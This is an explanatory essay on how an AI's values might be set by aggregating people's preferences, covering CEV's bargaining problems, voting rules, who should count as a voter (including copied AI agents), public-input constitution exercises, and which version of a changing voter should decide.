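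Cederborg's *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023) shows how this helps fanatics. In its example, a few people sincerely believe that everyone else is a heretic who deserves the worst punishment an AI could devise. Their delegates will vote for that punishment unless they get a better offer. The other delegates believe that a fanatic's ballot might be drawn, so they offer to vote for a lesser punishment. The fanatics' delegates accept if they prefer a certain lesser punishment to a small chance of the worst one. Nobody is bluffing, and the lesser punishment can still be terrible if the AI could devise something much worse.

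Yudkowsky gave a numerical version in a note added to the Arbital entry in 2023. He assumes that 1 per cent of the population are fanatics, and that an ordinary person values the best outcome at 1 and an empty future at 0. Without a deal, an ordinary person expects a 99 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 1 per cent chance of the worst.

| Value of the worst outcome | Expected value without a deal |
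|---|---|
| −1 | 0.98 |
| −10 | 0.89 |
| −100 | −0.01 |
| −1,000 | −9.01 |

In the third row, ordinary people would rather get nothing than risk the draw, so the fanatics can claim the whole future. In the last row, the others would even accept a guaranteed outcome of −9. People can extract more the more harm they want to do, because they can offer to give it up, which someone who wishes nobody ill cannot do. Yudkowsky agreed with Cederborg that this is more than enough reason not to use a random draw as the starting point for bargaining.

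The table also shows that the example is weaker if the worst possible outcome is less extreme. If that outcome is only ten times as bad as the best is good, the fanatics can extract about a tenth of the value of the future. In the comments on *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg concedes that the deal would fail if the lesser punishment were already close to the worst possible. He thinks this unlikely, because a very capable AI could design something worse than its victim can comprehend. He also denies that the danger depends on a negligible probability, since one person in a hundred, or even in a thousand, is not negligible.

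Delegates could instead vote without imagining a draw. But then the 51 per cent are certain of victory again, and nothing protects the minority.

### Whether cruel wishes would survive reflection

One commenter argued that the fanatics might stop being fanatics after the reflection that CEV assumes. Heresy may mean nothing to people who know what the universe is really like, and much moral disagreement may come from differences in experience and learning. But the commenter saw only a 20 per cent chance that such beliefs would disappear, and cited survey results in which more than 16 per cent of people agreed that they would like to make some others suffer even if it meant going to hell with them.

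Cederborg answers that the wish to punish can be a value rather than a factual mistake, so learning more facts gives people no reason to drop it. He derives this value from common moral feelings that wrongdoers deserve punishment, that anyone able to punish them has a duty to do so, and that nobody who neglects this duty should rule the world. He also opposes adjusting the method of reflection until people with this value become harmless, because that would rewrite their morality in ways they would find horrific and could have side effects on everyone else.

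Reflection is a fairly good answer to the first of these dangers but a poor one to the last, because the last requires it to reach far more people. If it changes the minds of two people in every hundred, the 51 per cent lose their majority. To remove the fanatics' bargaining power it must reach nearly all of them, and in Bob's case it must reach everyone.

### Dave's knuckles and Sen's paradox

Cederborg believes all three methods fail because none gives people a special say over the wishes that concern them. In his example, Dave likes cracking his knuckles and wants to keep liking it, but everyone else wants him to stop liking it. They all feel equally strongly and disagree about nothing else. The group is in effect voting on a reward change for one person. An AI that does what the group wants will change Dave, while an AI that gives him a special say over such changes will leave him alone.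 Cederborg concludes that no AI can both carry out a group's will and give each member this protection.

Cederborg denies that leaving Dave alone defies the population's will. He argues that a population has no will until somebody picks a rule for settling its disagreements, and different rules produce different wills. The individuals exist before anyone picks a rule, and he thinks they are the ones to protect. What is good for a population may be bad for its members, just as what is good for a person may be bad for the person's cells. Someone who wanted to move their mind into a computer, for example, might be happy to let every cell die.

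Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that individual rights can conflict even with a preference everyone shares. In his example, there is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. A prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let a libertine read it. The libertine would most like the prude to read it. His second choice is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it.

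If the prude may decide what the prude reads, "nobody reads it" must rank above "the prude reads it". If the libertine has the same right, "the libertine reads it" must rank above "nobody reads it". But both would rather the prude read it than the libertine. These three rankings form a cycle, so every outcome violates either somebody's right or a preference that everyone shares. Sen proved that no method of group choice avoids this conflict for every possible set of preferences, even if it gives only two people the final say over one private matter each.

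The cycle disappears if the method ignores preferences about what other people read. The prude then doesn't read the book and the libertine does. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a similar proposal in the 1970s. He argued that a fair count should leave out "external" preferences, which concern what other people get. Cederborg's narrower version would have an AI take a preference about Steve into account only if it counts as concern for Steve's well-being or if Steve approves. The fanatics' wishes would no longer count, so they would have nothing to trade, and Dave could keep cracking his knuckles. Because approval is enough, the prude and the libertine could still make a deal.

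The difficulty is deciding what counts as concern. The prude may sincerely believe the novel would corrupt the libertine, and a fanatic may believe that punishment saves souls. Cederborg says any common-sense reading of the rule stops the fanatics. That claim is plausible for endless torture but less so for ordinary paternalism.

An agent that votes on everybody's reward weights is also voting on what other agents value. Suppose each agent could veto changes to its own weights. A, who lives upstream, would keep its ideal weights of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and go on drawing heavily, leaving B and C downstream with no water. So a workable right must protect what an agent values without protecting everything it does to others. Under such a right, the population could restrict A's water use but could not change A's weights to make it want less water.

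### Comparing vetoes and shares

A constitution can protect certain rights from any vote. This protects Dave and the 49 per cent directly, but someone has to list the rights first. A vote can't produce that list, because the 51 per cent would leave out whatever protected the rest. The essay *Can AI learn human societal norms from social feedback* rejects popularity as a test of what is right. It favours principles that protect everyone's autonomy, while acknowledging that these are not neutral, since people who put the overall good first may reject them. In Dave's population nobody has any preference about individual autonomy, so a designer who protects Dave is applying a value that no member holds.

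A requirement that nobody be made worse off favors whoever does well out of the starting point, even though it seems to avoid choosing between values. For A, B and C, it would allow a move from (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) to (0.55, 0.25, 0.2), which is closer to all three ideals. But farmers draw lightly only if harm avoidance has more than half the weight of own gain. Every set of weights that meets this condition is at least 0.185 from A's ideal, compared with 0.14 for the old weights, so A would veto it and heavy draws would continue.

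In a population of billions, the requirement may rule out every action. Cederborg argues that anything a powerful AI does, including nothing, would make things worse for somebody. For this to be true, there need only be one person who can't accept an AI that lets heretics go unpunished and one heretic who can't accept punishment. The conflict need not involve malice. In another of his examples, two followers of ancient Egyptian religion each think they have a sacred duty to rebuild a different ruined temple, and both temples need the same stones.

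A commenter replied with a case in which a bargain is possible. One fanatic and nine heretics have twenty new pieces of cake to share, and the fanatic resents every piece a heretic gets as much as he enjoys one of his own. If he gets eleven and each heretic gets one, he still gains the equivalent of two pieces, and everyone is better off. Hatred doesn't rule out agreement as long as the person who hates will accept something in return. Only absolute demands rule it out, but among billions of people a few probably have them. Designers could ignore such demands, but then they would have to choose which ones to ignore.

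Proportional representation gives minorities a share of the decisions instead of a veto. In *Proportional Representation for Artificial Intelligence*, Peters (2024) gives the example of 60 per cent of raters who dislike emojis in a chatbot's answers and 40 per cent who enjoy them. If developers settle each answer by majority, no answer will include emojis. A proportional method keeps track of who has already won and would include them in about 40 per cent of answers.

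Phragmén's rule, first proposed in 1894, does this step by step. Suppose 60 voters form a majority and 40 a minority, and each decision costs 120 coins, split equally among the winning option's supporters. A win then costs each majority voter 2 coins and each minority voter 3. The rule chooses the option whose supporters would each have paid the least in total, including for the current decision. The majority wins the first decision, the minority the second and the majority the third. The fourth is a tie at 6 coins each, and whichever side loses it wins the fifth, so the majority wins three of the five and the minority two. More generally, if 30 per cent of voters can always agree on at least one option, they will approve of at least 30 per cent of the decisions.

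In preliminary tests on the Moral Machine data, Peters and colleagues found that proportional methods produced decisions that took several viewpoints into account. A Borda-style count followed the majority, and a single model trained on everyone's answers largely did too. Proportional methods work well for the permanent losers that Feffer and colleagues worried about, but they protect poorly against cruelty, because a hostile majority of 51 per cent would still control 51 per cent of the decisions and could do irreparable harm with the first one. Proportionality also assumes that disagreements are about taste or interests. Peters notes that majority rule might be more accurate for factual questions, and people who expect a vote to find moral truths could say the same about moral questions.

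The veto rule that Alamdari and colleagues adapted for policies, known as the proportional veto core, comes from the economist Hervé Moulin, who introduced it in 1981. If $k$ of $n$ voters agree, they can veto

$$\left\lceil \frac{mk}{n} \right\rceil - 1$$

of $m$ options, where the brackets mean rounding up. With ten options, 49 voters out of 100 can veto their four worst and the other 51 can veto their five worst, so at least one option always remains. A single fanatic among 100 voters can't veto anything, while the other 99 can veto up to nine options, including the fanatic's favourite. The fanatic gains nothing from wanting something dreadful, which is a clear improvement on bargaining against a random draw.

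But this protection depends on who writes the list of options. If six of the ten are versions of the same cruelty, the 49 can veto only four of them. The majority can then veto the four harmless options and one of the cruel ones, so a cruel option wins. Very small groups also have almost no veto, so Dave would lose. Under Moulin's rule, a group's protection grows with its size, whereas a constitutional right is supposed to protect even one person. To choose between these two ideas by voting, a population would first have to decide how to count that vote.

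### Standards for particular roles

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues propose that people negotiate separate standards for each social role an AI system fills, instead of looking for one set of preferences to serve all of humanity. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and an assistant should help its user without harming others. When people disagree about a standard, those with the most at stake might have more say. For instance, copyright holders could have a veto over a chatbot writing copyrighted stories, even if most users might enjoy it.

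This has practical advantages. People can agree on traffic rules without agreeing on how much equality is worth, and nobody has to compare one person's gains with another's. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that any company or government able to build an AI for everyone's combined preferences would have an incentive to do so, and they fear that trying could concentrate power.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that negotiations can fail. Where one group's system barely affects anyone else, each group can run its own. Designers could also follow standards that people would hypothetically agree to, but someone would have to work out what those standards are, and Rawls and Harsanyi reached very different answers in their own careful attempts. Disagreement is most dangerous when a system seriously harms outsiders. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope that people will at least negotiate minimum safety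 standards to avoid the worst outcomes. A minority of 49 per cent would need a firmer guarantee, since a majority with a powerful AI on its side has little reason to negotiate.

Defenders of aggregation can reply that separate vetoes may leave everybody worse off. Suppose there are ten people and ten projects, and each project takes 1 unit of welfare from a different person and gives 1 to each of the other nine. Everyone gains 8 if all the projects go ahead, but nobody gains anything if each person vetoes the project that hurts them. The ten could negotiate an agreement not to use their vetoes, but the terms get much harder to agree on when the losses are unequal or fall repeatedly on the same people. Someone then has to decide how much one person's loss counts against another's gain. Anyone who accepts the premises of Harsanyi's aggregation theorem must decide this with a weighted sum. On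 this view, rights and role-based standards are useful tools, to be chosen by their effect on total welfare.

The reply is strong for copyright and traffic, but it doesn't give the 49 per cent the guarantee that a right would. Their total loss of 4,900 outweighs the pleasure of 51 mildly cruel people at 0.01 each, but it would not outweigh the pleasure of 500,000 such people. A believer in rights thinks no number of spectators could justify the suffering. Harsanyi himself avoided this result in 1977 by leaving sadism, envy, resentment and malice out of the sum, so he too set a limit before counting anyone's preferences.

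## Who gets a vote

A right can protect someone who has no vote, such as Dave, but a proportional share or a veto helps only those on the list of voters. It therefore matters who draws up the list, and their choice of voters can also decide the result before anyone votes.

### A vote on who may vote

Suppose two more farmers, D and E, move to the river, both with the same ideal weights as A. A, B and C have already voted 2 to 1 for the change to (0.5, 0.2, 0.3). If D and E could vote, the change would fail 3 to 2, so B and C have a reason to keep them out. A proposal to admit the newcomers would fail 2 to 1 if only A, B and C voted, but pass 3 to 2 if all five did. Each group would confirm itself as the electorate, and a further vote to choose between the two groups would also require deciding who can vote.

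Political theorists call the question of who gets a vote the boundary problem. Robert Dahl complained in 1970 that the great philosophers of democracy had almost totally neglected it. Frederick Whelan concluded in 1983 that democracy can't solve it, because a group has to exist before it can decide anything democratically. Arrhenius's *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* discusses Northern Ireland and the Good Friday Agreement, which voters on both sides of the Irish border approved. A unionist might have preferred a referendum of the whole United Kingdom, or of Northern Ireland alone. An Irish nationalist would have called those boundaries arbitrary. Both could be sincere democrats, and they couldn't have settled the disagreement by referendum, because they would first have had to agree on who could vote in it.

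Arrhenius is less pessimistic than Whelan because he separates democracy as an ideal, such as a fair distribution of power, from democracy as a practical method. The regress is fatal only if every legitimate decision has to come from a vote. People can use an ideal to identify the right voters directly, and then argue about whether it is a good ideal. This seems right, but it means that a population hoping to find its moral principles by voting must adopt at least one of them without a vote.

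### Four possible electorates

Democratic theorists have proposed several such ideals. They diverge sharply when the decision is a reward change that would bind everyone.

| Who votes | Main reason | Result for a reward change that binds everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Members of an existing state | States already have institutions that work | One state's citizens rewrite everybody else's values |
| All who are affected | People should have a say in what affects them | Animals and future people have a claim too |
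| All who are subject to the decision | Coercion needs the consent of those it binds | Every agent whose weights would change has a claim, including artificial ones |
| Everyone | No boundary is fair | Someone must still decide who counts as "everyone" |

The case for existing states is mostly practical. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their borders may have arbitrary origins, but states have developed better ways of holding power to account than any rival, and redrawing borders invites conflict. Song's *The boundary problem in democratic theory* also defends the state as the proper boundary. This is a reasonable answer for a reward change that binds only the state's own members, but it fails badly for one that binds the world.

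The opening chapter of *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (Fung and Gray, 2024) explains why territorial electorates once made more sense. People who live close together usually deal with one another often, on many matters, with large consequences and little chance of avoiding it. Those dealings justify deciding together, and living close together used to be a good guide to who had them. Now a state's policies on war or farm surpluses can affect people on other continents. States also claim the right to prosecute foreigners abroad for counterfeiting their currency or planning terrorism, so even a rule that gives votes only to people bound by the law would extend well beyond the border. Fung and Gray suspect that present voters resist extending the vote mainly to protect a privilege, much as middle-class Britons who gained the vote in 1832 were reluctant to share it.

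Giving a vote to everyone affected sounds fairer, but deciding who is affected is hard. If only people for whom something actually changes count, then who gets a vote depends on the result, which depends on who votes. If everyone the decision could have affected counts, the group has almost no limit. In the encyclopedia's example, buying a candy bar affects poor people in South Asia, because the buyer could have sent them the money. In 2007, Robert Goodin accepted this broader definition, which leads towards giving nearly everyone a vote on nearly everything.

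Reward changes make the difficulty worse, because the vote is partly about what counts as a loss. Say a villager's income stays the same while the neighbours get rich. The villager has lost something only if the reward gives weight to equality, and the loss grows with that weight. So an organiser can't list the affected parties without first taking a view on the weights.

The philosopher Arash Abizadeh proposed in 2008 that the vote should instead go to everyone whom a decision coerces or places under a duty. For ordinary laws, this excludes people downwind of another country's factories, because that country's laws don't bind them. The rule is clearer for reward changes, which bind the agents whose weights will change. Overwriting what an agent wants also controls it more intimately than a law does, so the agent has a stronger claim to be heard. If the change is permanent, it will also bind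 agents not yet born or built. It won't bind cattle, so this rule gives them no vote, though they may have more to lose than anyone.

In *Democratically Binding* (2011), Goodin holds that an ideal democracy could have no limit on who votes but should still limit what they vote about. Miller, in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, rejects both the all-affected and the all-subjected principle as they stand. He argues that theorists should settle together whom a decision binds, who makes it and which issues it covers. A small electorate could decide a change that applied only to water and only to A, B and C, perhaps with some say for the people downstream. A permanent change to everyone's whole list of weights would need a far larger electorate.

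### Three decisions before any counting

Choosing the electorate is only an organiser's first decision. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, divides the work into standing (whose values count), measurement (how to find out what those values are) and aggregation (how to combine them). Baum's main claim is that designers must make all three decisions on ethical grounds at the outset. They can't "let the AI figure it out", because these decisions determine how the AI would do so.

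A self-driving car illustrates the first two. If it learns how fast to drive from its occupants, other people who have to live with the pollution have no standing. Suppose one occupant is an environmentalist who drives fast. The car will speed if it learns from how she drives, but slow down if it learns from how she says people ought to drive. The choice of measurement can make a large difference. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount the future, with annual rates from −6 per cent to infinity. Depending on the study used, an AI could give the future more weight than the present, or no weight at all.

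Baum uses this to argue against three common reasons for basing an AI's values on society's. The first is that crowds are wise, but judging whether they are requires a separate standard for a wise answer. The second is that designers would rather leave ethics to others, which they can't do. The third is that designers have no right to impose their values on everybody. Baum gives this some weight but thinks it is weak, since designers still impose their views on standing, measurement and aggregation. Whether future generations count, for example, may matter more than whether the AI takes its values from a vote or from a fixed theory.

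The third reason is probably stronger than Baum allows. Designers who disagree about how much equality matters may still agree on a list of voters, which leaves them far fewer choices to defend. But this helps only if they can't foresee how the people on the list will vote. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, warns that designers could choose whichever defensible option gives them the result they want. For example, B and C could find a respectable argument for requiring several years' residence by the river.

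### Children, future people, animals and machines

About a quarter of all people are under 15. Electorates routinely exclude them on the grounds that they aren't yet able, intellectually or morally, to make a reasoned choice. Baum thinks excluding children may not matter much as long as their parents have standing, since parents invest heavily in their children's success. But children's values can differ from their parents'. Baum notes that younger people tend to be more accepting of gay and transgender people, so a higher voting age would shift the result on that question.

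Future people can't answer a survey, and they could outnumber the living many times over. Present voters usually give the future less weight than the present, so leaving future people out could harm them greatly. A vote may also determine which of them ever exist. Baum imagines a powerful AI deciding whether humanity should turn into something "posthuman". Most present humans might refuse, but the posthumans would presumably want to come into existence, so an organiser who included them would nearly decide the outcome.

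The hard part of giving animals a vote is finding out what they would vote for. Researchers can observe a cow's behaviour or scan its brain, but a human has to interpret the results. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that dedicated representatives could speak for animals and small children. *Defining the demos* (2012) argues instead that democracy is about people acting together, so only agents can have a vote, and not everything with interests is an agent. On this view, the way to protect a cow is to limit what the voters may do to it. No majority can outvote such a limit, but a representative can speak up in cases that nobody foresaw when writing the limits, such as when a farm robot has to trade its animals' comfort against the price of milk.

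Artificial agents' values may be the easiest to measure, since an analyst might be able to work them out from the agents' code. Scholars disagree about whether such agents should have standing at all. Baum cites the legal scholar F. Patrick Hubbard, who holds that a machine with the attributes that qualify humans for legal standing should have it too, and that refusing would undermine the egalitarian basis of democracy. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy replies that nobody should build such machines.

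### Why CEV starts from living humans

Yudkowsky's CEV would extrapolate the wishes of every human now alive. The Arbital entry gives three reasons for leaving out other mammals. Including them could be a mistake, and if it isn't, humans who had thought longer would realise this and bring animals in. Extrapolated animals might also want terrible things, such as ruling over other animals. And it is fair for people who care about animals to use their own share of influence to protect them, instead of having the programmers build the protection in.

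The entry admits that the first two reasons would also let the AI's builders leave out the rest of humanity, trusting their own extrapolated wishes to bring everyone in if that was right. The case for including everyone alive therefore depends mostly on the third reason and a point about politics. "Everyone alive" is a simple boundary that people can expect one another to settle on, and it includes everybody who might resist a project that ignored them, whereas animals, aliens and the dead would not resist.

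Like animals, very young children and uncontacted tribes won't protest being left out. The entry still includes them, because ignoring powerless living people would be rotten and because they will be around in the future that the AI shapes. Both reasons also apply to animals, so leaving animals out is the weakest part of the case.

An unsigned commenter below the entry objects to the political argument. If the aim is to prevent a fight, the commenter asks, why not give people influence in proportion to the power they already have, so that nobody gains by fighting? Equal votes would drastically cut the influence of researchers, investors and regulators. The commenter also lists other possible electorates, including all humans who have ever lived and all the people who would have lived in future, and finds no obvious best choice among them.

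The entry also raises the possibility that 90 per cent of people, even after reflection, would happily keep artificial people as slaves. As a safeguard, it gives those who contributed to the project a veto in addition to the vote everyone has. The AI would use their extrapolated wishes to determine whether they would accept the result. If they would reject it, the AI would extrapolate everyone again, leaving out whatever parts of them would ignore others if given unchecked power. If the contributors would reject this result too, the AI would shut down.

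The philosopher Adrià Moret argued in 2023 that CEV should start from all sentient beings, mainly because the reasons for extrapolating the values of all humanity, instead of only the builders' values, apply equally to other beings that can suffer. Leaving those beings out makes their fate depend on whether humans turn out to be kind after reflection. If they don't, the suffering could be immense, especially if the future contains large numbers of sentient artificial minds.

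Moret claims that there are strong reasons for including all sentient beings in the vote, though other considerations might outweigh them. One objection is that a vast alien civilisation might mildly dislike our existence. With enough aliens, their small gains from our disappearance would outweigh our losses, and an AI that simply added up gains and losses would get rid of us. This is a good objection to simple addition, but restricting the vote to humans doesn't remove the problem, since a human majority could dislike a human minority in the same way. The example does show that a larger electorate needs stronger limits on what it may decide.

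### What copies do to a vote

Counting artificial agents as voters raises a problem that no human electorate has had, because someone can copy a program in seconds. Suppose A is a program and its owner adds three copies. A's ideal weights then get four of the six votes.

| Method | A, B and C | With three copies of A |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) | passes 2 to 1 | fails 4 to 2 |
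| Majority votes among X, Y and Z | cycle | X wins in any order |
| Average of ideal weights | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | (0.467, 0.317, 0.217) |
| Medians, scaled to add up to 1 | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) |
| Chance that a random dictator has A's ideals | 1 in 3 | 2 in 3 |

A's side now wins under every method except random dictatorship, where its chance doubles, and averaging, where it gets a compromise that leans its way. Even that compromise is enough for A's purposes, because it gives harm avoidance less than half the weight of own gain and the farmers go back to drawing heavily. Two copies would not have caused this. A supermajority rule doesn't stop A's side, because four votes in six is 66.7 per cent, above the 64 per cent threshold.

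The copies also make the result look better, because they remove the majority cycle and the order of votes no longer matters. Someone who saw only the results might conclude that the population had found a lasting principle, even though the only change was that A's owner copied a file.

Social choice theory has a well-developed answer to copies, but it concerns copies of options. In 1987 Nicolaus Tideman introduced the idea that options are clones if every voter ranks them next to one another, and that a voting rule is independent of clones if adding a clone neither helps nor hurts the option it resembles. If voters name only their favourite, a clone hurts that option because the two split their supporters. Under the Borda count a clone can help, as when (0.5, 0.5, 0) broke the tie in X's favour. That option was a clone of X because A, B and C all ranked it directly below X. Tideman's ranked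 pairs rule is independent of clones.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, extended the idea to training language models, where the options are answers and many answers are nearly the same. They required that adding a near-duplicate should barely change the fitted reward, and proved that the standard fitting method does not meet this requirement. Their remedy weights each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data.

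In their illustration, the space is a square with sides of length 1, and answers at three of its corners have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a fourth answer very close to one of the two weighted 0.375 reduces that answer's weight to 0.025 and gives the new answer 0.395. Together the two neighboring answers have 0.42, only a little more than the original had alone, and the other two answers lose very little.

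They also tried it on descriptions of Paris. A language model wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of reader, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding near-duplicates changed the highest-scoring topic from romance to art with standard fitting, but hardly changed the scores with the new weights.

None of this stops A's owner, who copied a voter. The same trick could apply to voters, with each one counting for less the more its ideals resemble those of other voters. A and its copies would then share roughly one vote, and the original result would return. But four people who had independently come to agree would also share one vote, and a lone eccentric would count for as much as a million people with the same view. This would be absurd in a search for principles that nearly everyone endorses, because a view would gain no weight as more people came to hold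 it.

So whoever counts the votes has to know where the voters came from, which they can't learn from the ballots. One possible rule is that all copies of one original share a single vote. That would work when the owner first makes the copies, but it is less clearly fair after ten years, when they have led separate lives and perhaps changed their minds. The owner could also avoid the rule by training new agents from scratch to share A's ideals, much as parents and schools do with children.

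Baum likens the exclusion of artificial agents merely because they would win to apartheid, under which South Africa's white minority denied the black majority the vote. The comparison is fair if the agents really are moral equals, though unlike the black majority, they might have been created to win an election. Baum also points out that violence can change an electorate as effectively as copying. Giving a vote to everyone now alive does not correct for past killings, so the values of Indigenous peoples in the Americas count for less than they would have without genocide.

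### Choosing a simulated population

A researcher who simulates a vote on reward changes has the same power as A's owner, and may use it without noticing. The researcher has to choose a starting population, and "random weights" can mean several things.

Two neutral-sounding ways of assigning weights to agents can lead to different voting results. Suppose one programmer draws each agent's weight on own gain evenly between 0 and 1, then divides the rest between equality and harm avoidance. Another draws evenly from all the lists of three weights that add up to 1. High weights on own gain are rarer in the second population because they leave less room for the other two weights to vary. The share of agents whose weight on own gain exceeds $t$ is $1-t$ in the first population and $(1-t)^2$ in the second. Setting each share equal to one half gives medians of 0.5 and about 0.29. If the agents then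 vote on this weight alone, without any learning or persuasion, each population settles on its median.

Repeating the vote in a hundred scenarios doesn't help if the same agents vote each time. The researcher also has to vary the population, and can then report the result as a condition on its makeup. For example, the change to (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) passes as long as agents with A's ideals make up less than half of a population in which the rest resemble B and C. This claim is narrower than a universal principle, but it is true whoever chose the population, and readers can judge whether any real population meets the condition.

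### Who has actually taken part

Most of the people who have shaped language models' values were paid raters. Conitzer and colleagues list crowdwork sites such as Mechanical Turk among the usual sources, and suggest using methods for selecting citizens' assemblies instead. Even within a fixed group, some people end up having more influence than others. Slides for Stanford's course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* describe an AI assistant that learns from a conference's 5,000 reviewers. If it learns most from those who write most, it will serve senior academics better than overworked junior ones. The junior reviewers then use it less, so it learns less from them. In the slides' example, a 10 per cent advantage grows to 40 per cent after 15 rounds. Setting a minimum number of questions for each group slows this down but makes learning somewhat less efficient.

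Two AI companies have consulted a wider public. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults to help write a constitution, the list of principles that a language model learns to follow. They chose participants to be broadly representative of the country by age, gender, income and region. On Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own, the participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers kept the statements that had enough support across groups with different opinions.

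About half of the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. It put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. Anthropic trained one model on each constitution. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in tests and was about as good as the other at language and mathematics. This is encouraging, but the participants were American, and a method that drops divisive statements will find agreement among any group that takes part.

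In an international exercise that OpenAI reported in August 2025, more than 1,000 people ranked possible answers to questions on which values differ. OpenAI compared their rankings with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The rankings mostly matched the Spec. Where they didn't, OpenAI drew up possible amendments, adopted some and left others for later. It rejected one that would have allowed more political content tailored to particular audiences. In Baum's terms, the company decided on standing, measurement and aggregation, and also chose which results to accept.

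## Which version of a changing voter should be heard

When a reward change applies to the voters themselves, it also changes the weights they use to judge it. The same people may therefore give opposite answers before and after the change, so the organiser must decide when to ask them as well as who votes.

### Verdicts before and after

Suppose all the farmers along the river share the same weights and have no other ideals, so they judge every outcome by their current weights. One proposal is the familiar move from (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) to (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), which replaces heavy draws with light ones. Another is a move from (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) to (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), which the farmers consider because a buyer will pay high prices to farmers who care strongly about equality. The deal would raise a typical farmer's gain, but most of the money would go to the largest farms. The outcome scores (0.5, 0.6, 0.5)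 without the deal and (0.7, 0.3, 0.5) with it.

| Proposal | Old weights: without / with | New weights: without / with | Verdict before | Verdict after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light draws | 0.58 / 0.52 | 0.52 / 0.55 | against | for |
| The buyer's offer | 0.52 / 0.58 | 0.55 / 0.46 | for | against |

The farmers reject light draws, though they would have been glad of them afterwards. They accept the buyer's offer for the money and then resent the inequality, which they would hardly have minded before. Approval after the fact therefore proves little, since farmers with the old weights approve of heavy draws and farmers with weights of (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) approve of light ones. Neither group would vote to adopt the other's weights.

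In an extreme case, the reward would gain a fourth feature on which every outcome scores 1, and that feature would carry all the weight. Drought, flood and a good harvest would then earn the same perfect reward. The farmers would say they were satisfied in any later vote, whatever the scenario, and none would have a reason to undo the change. So if lasting approval were the test of a moral principle, being content with every outcome would pass more easily than fairness.

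### Wanting only what is available

In La Fontaine's fable, a hungry fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes*, Elster (1983) uses the term "adaptive preferences" for wants that have adjusted in this way to the available options. In the title chapter he asks why the satisfaction of wants should decide a social choice if a lack of options may have shaped those wants. A utilitarian would count no loss if someone kept the fox away from the grapes, since the fox no longer wants them, even though it stopped wanting them only because it expected to go without. In his preface to the book, Richard Holton adds that people whose wants adapted without limit would be satisfied whatever anyone did, so their satisfaction couldn't guide a choice.

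Elster does not object when people who know their limits deliberately cultivate wants that fit those limits, as a Stoic or a Buddhist might. He calls this character planning, and suggests that meta-preferences shape wants in this case, while blind drives shape the fox's. *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011) argues that this is too simple, citing the philosopher Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman brought up to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she wants to have only obedient wants, and this meta-preference unconsciously suppresses her reluctance. Yet her reluctance seems more her own than the meta-preference.

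Colburn instead asks whether a preference has an explanation that the person necessarily can't be aware of. A public vote on a reward change would usually pass this test, because the voters know what they are doing to themselves. An open vote for total contentment, which amounts to compulsory Stoicism, would pass too. The test is useful for detecting manipulation, but it can't show that a knowingly chosen change was good.

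### Weighing past, present and future selves

The voter before the change is the safest judge against corruption. *Model-based Utility Functions*, a 2011 paper on agents that can rewrite themselves, proves that an agent won't choose to modify its utility function (the rule by which it scores outcomes) if it judges the modification by its present one. The paper compares this with a result by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, under which an agent may rewrite its goals only after proving that the rewrite is useful by its present goals. The buyer's offer could pass that test, but light draws could not. Judging by present goals is thus a good defence against pointless changes, but it also blocks changes that people would come to value, and voters who judge this way can still be bought.

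In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes hearing more than one version of a person. In a 2021 blog post of the same name for Open for Debate, he describes a person as a collective of past, present and future selves. The present self makes the decisions for now but owes the others some consideration. Future selves count because they must live with the result, and past selves may count if their sacrifices made the present self's position possible.

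Pettigrew's Aggregate Utility Solution, as Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes it, values each outcome $o$ by a weighted sum over selves:

$$U(o) = \beta_1 u_1(o) + \beta_2 u_2(o) + \dots + \beta_n u_n(o)$$

Here $u_i$ is the utility function of self $i$, and the weights $\beta_i$ add up to 1. The person then combines these values with their current beliefs about how likely each outcome is.

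In the river example, the voter before the change prefers heavy draws by 0.06 and the voter after it prefers light draws by 0.03. If both score both outcomes, the change wins only when the later voter has more than two thirds of the weight. But a permanent change creates a later voter for every year it lasts. If each year's self counts equally, the selves from three years after the change are enough to outweigh the one earlier self who objected. The change therefore gains votes the longer it lasts, much as A's owner gained votes by copying a program.

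The later voter may also never exist. If the farmers reject light draws, nobody ever holds the weights that favour them. When only the selves who would live through an outcome may score it, rejection earns 0.58 from both the earlier and later selves. Light draws earn 0.52 from one and 0.55 from the other, so the change loses at any weighting. This rule protects much less well against total contentment. Even if the earlier self scored the resulting outcome at zero, the later self would score it at 1, and with 60 per cent of the weight that gives 0.6, more than rejection earns. If both selves score both outcomes instead, the contented self scores them equally and the earlier self decides, so protection against contentment depends on the seemingly minor detail of which selves score which outcomes.

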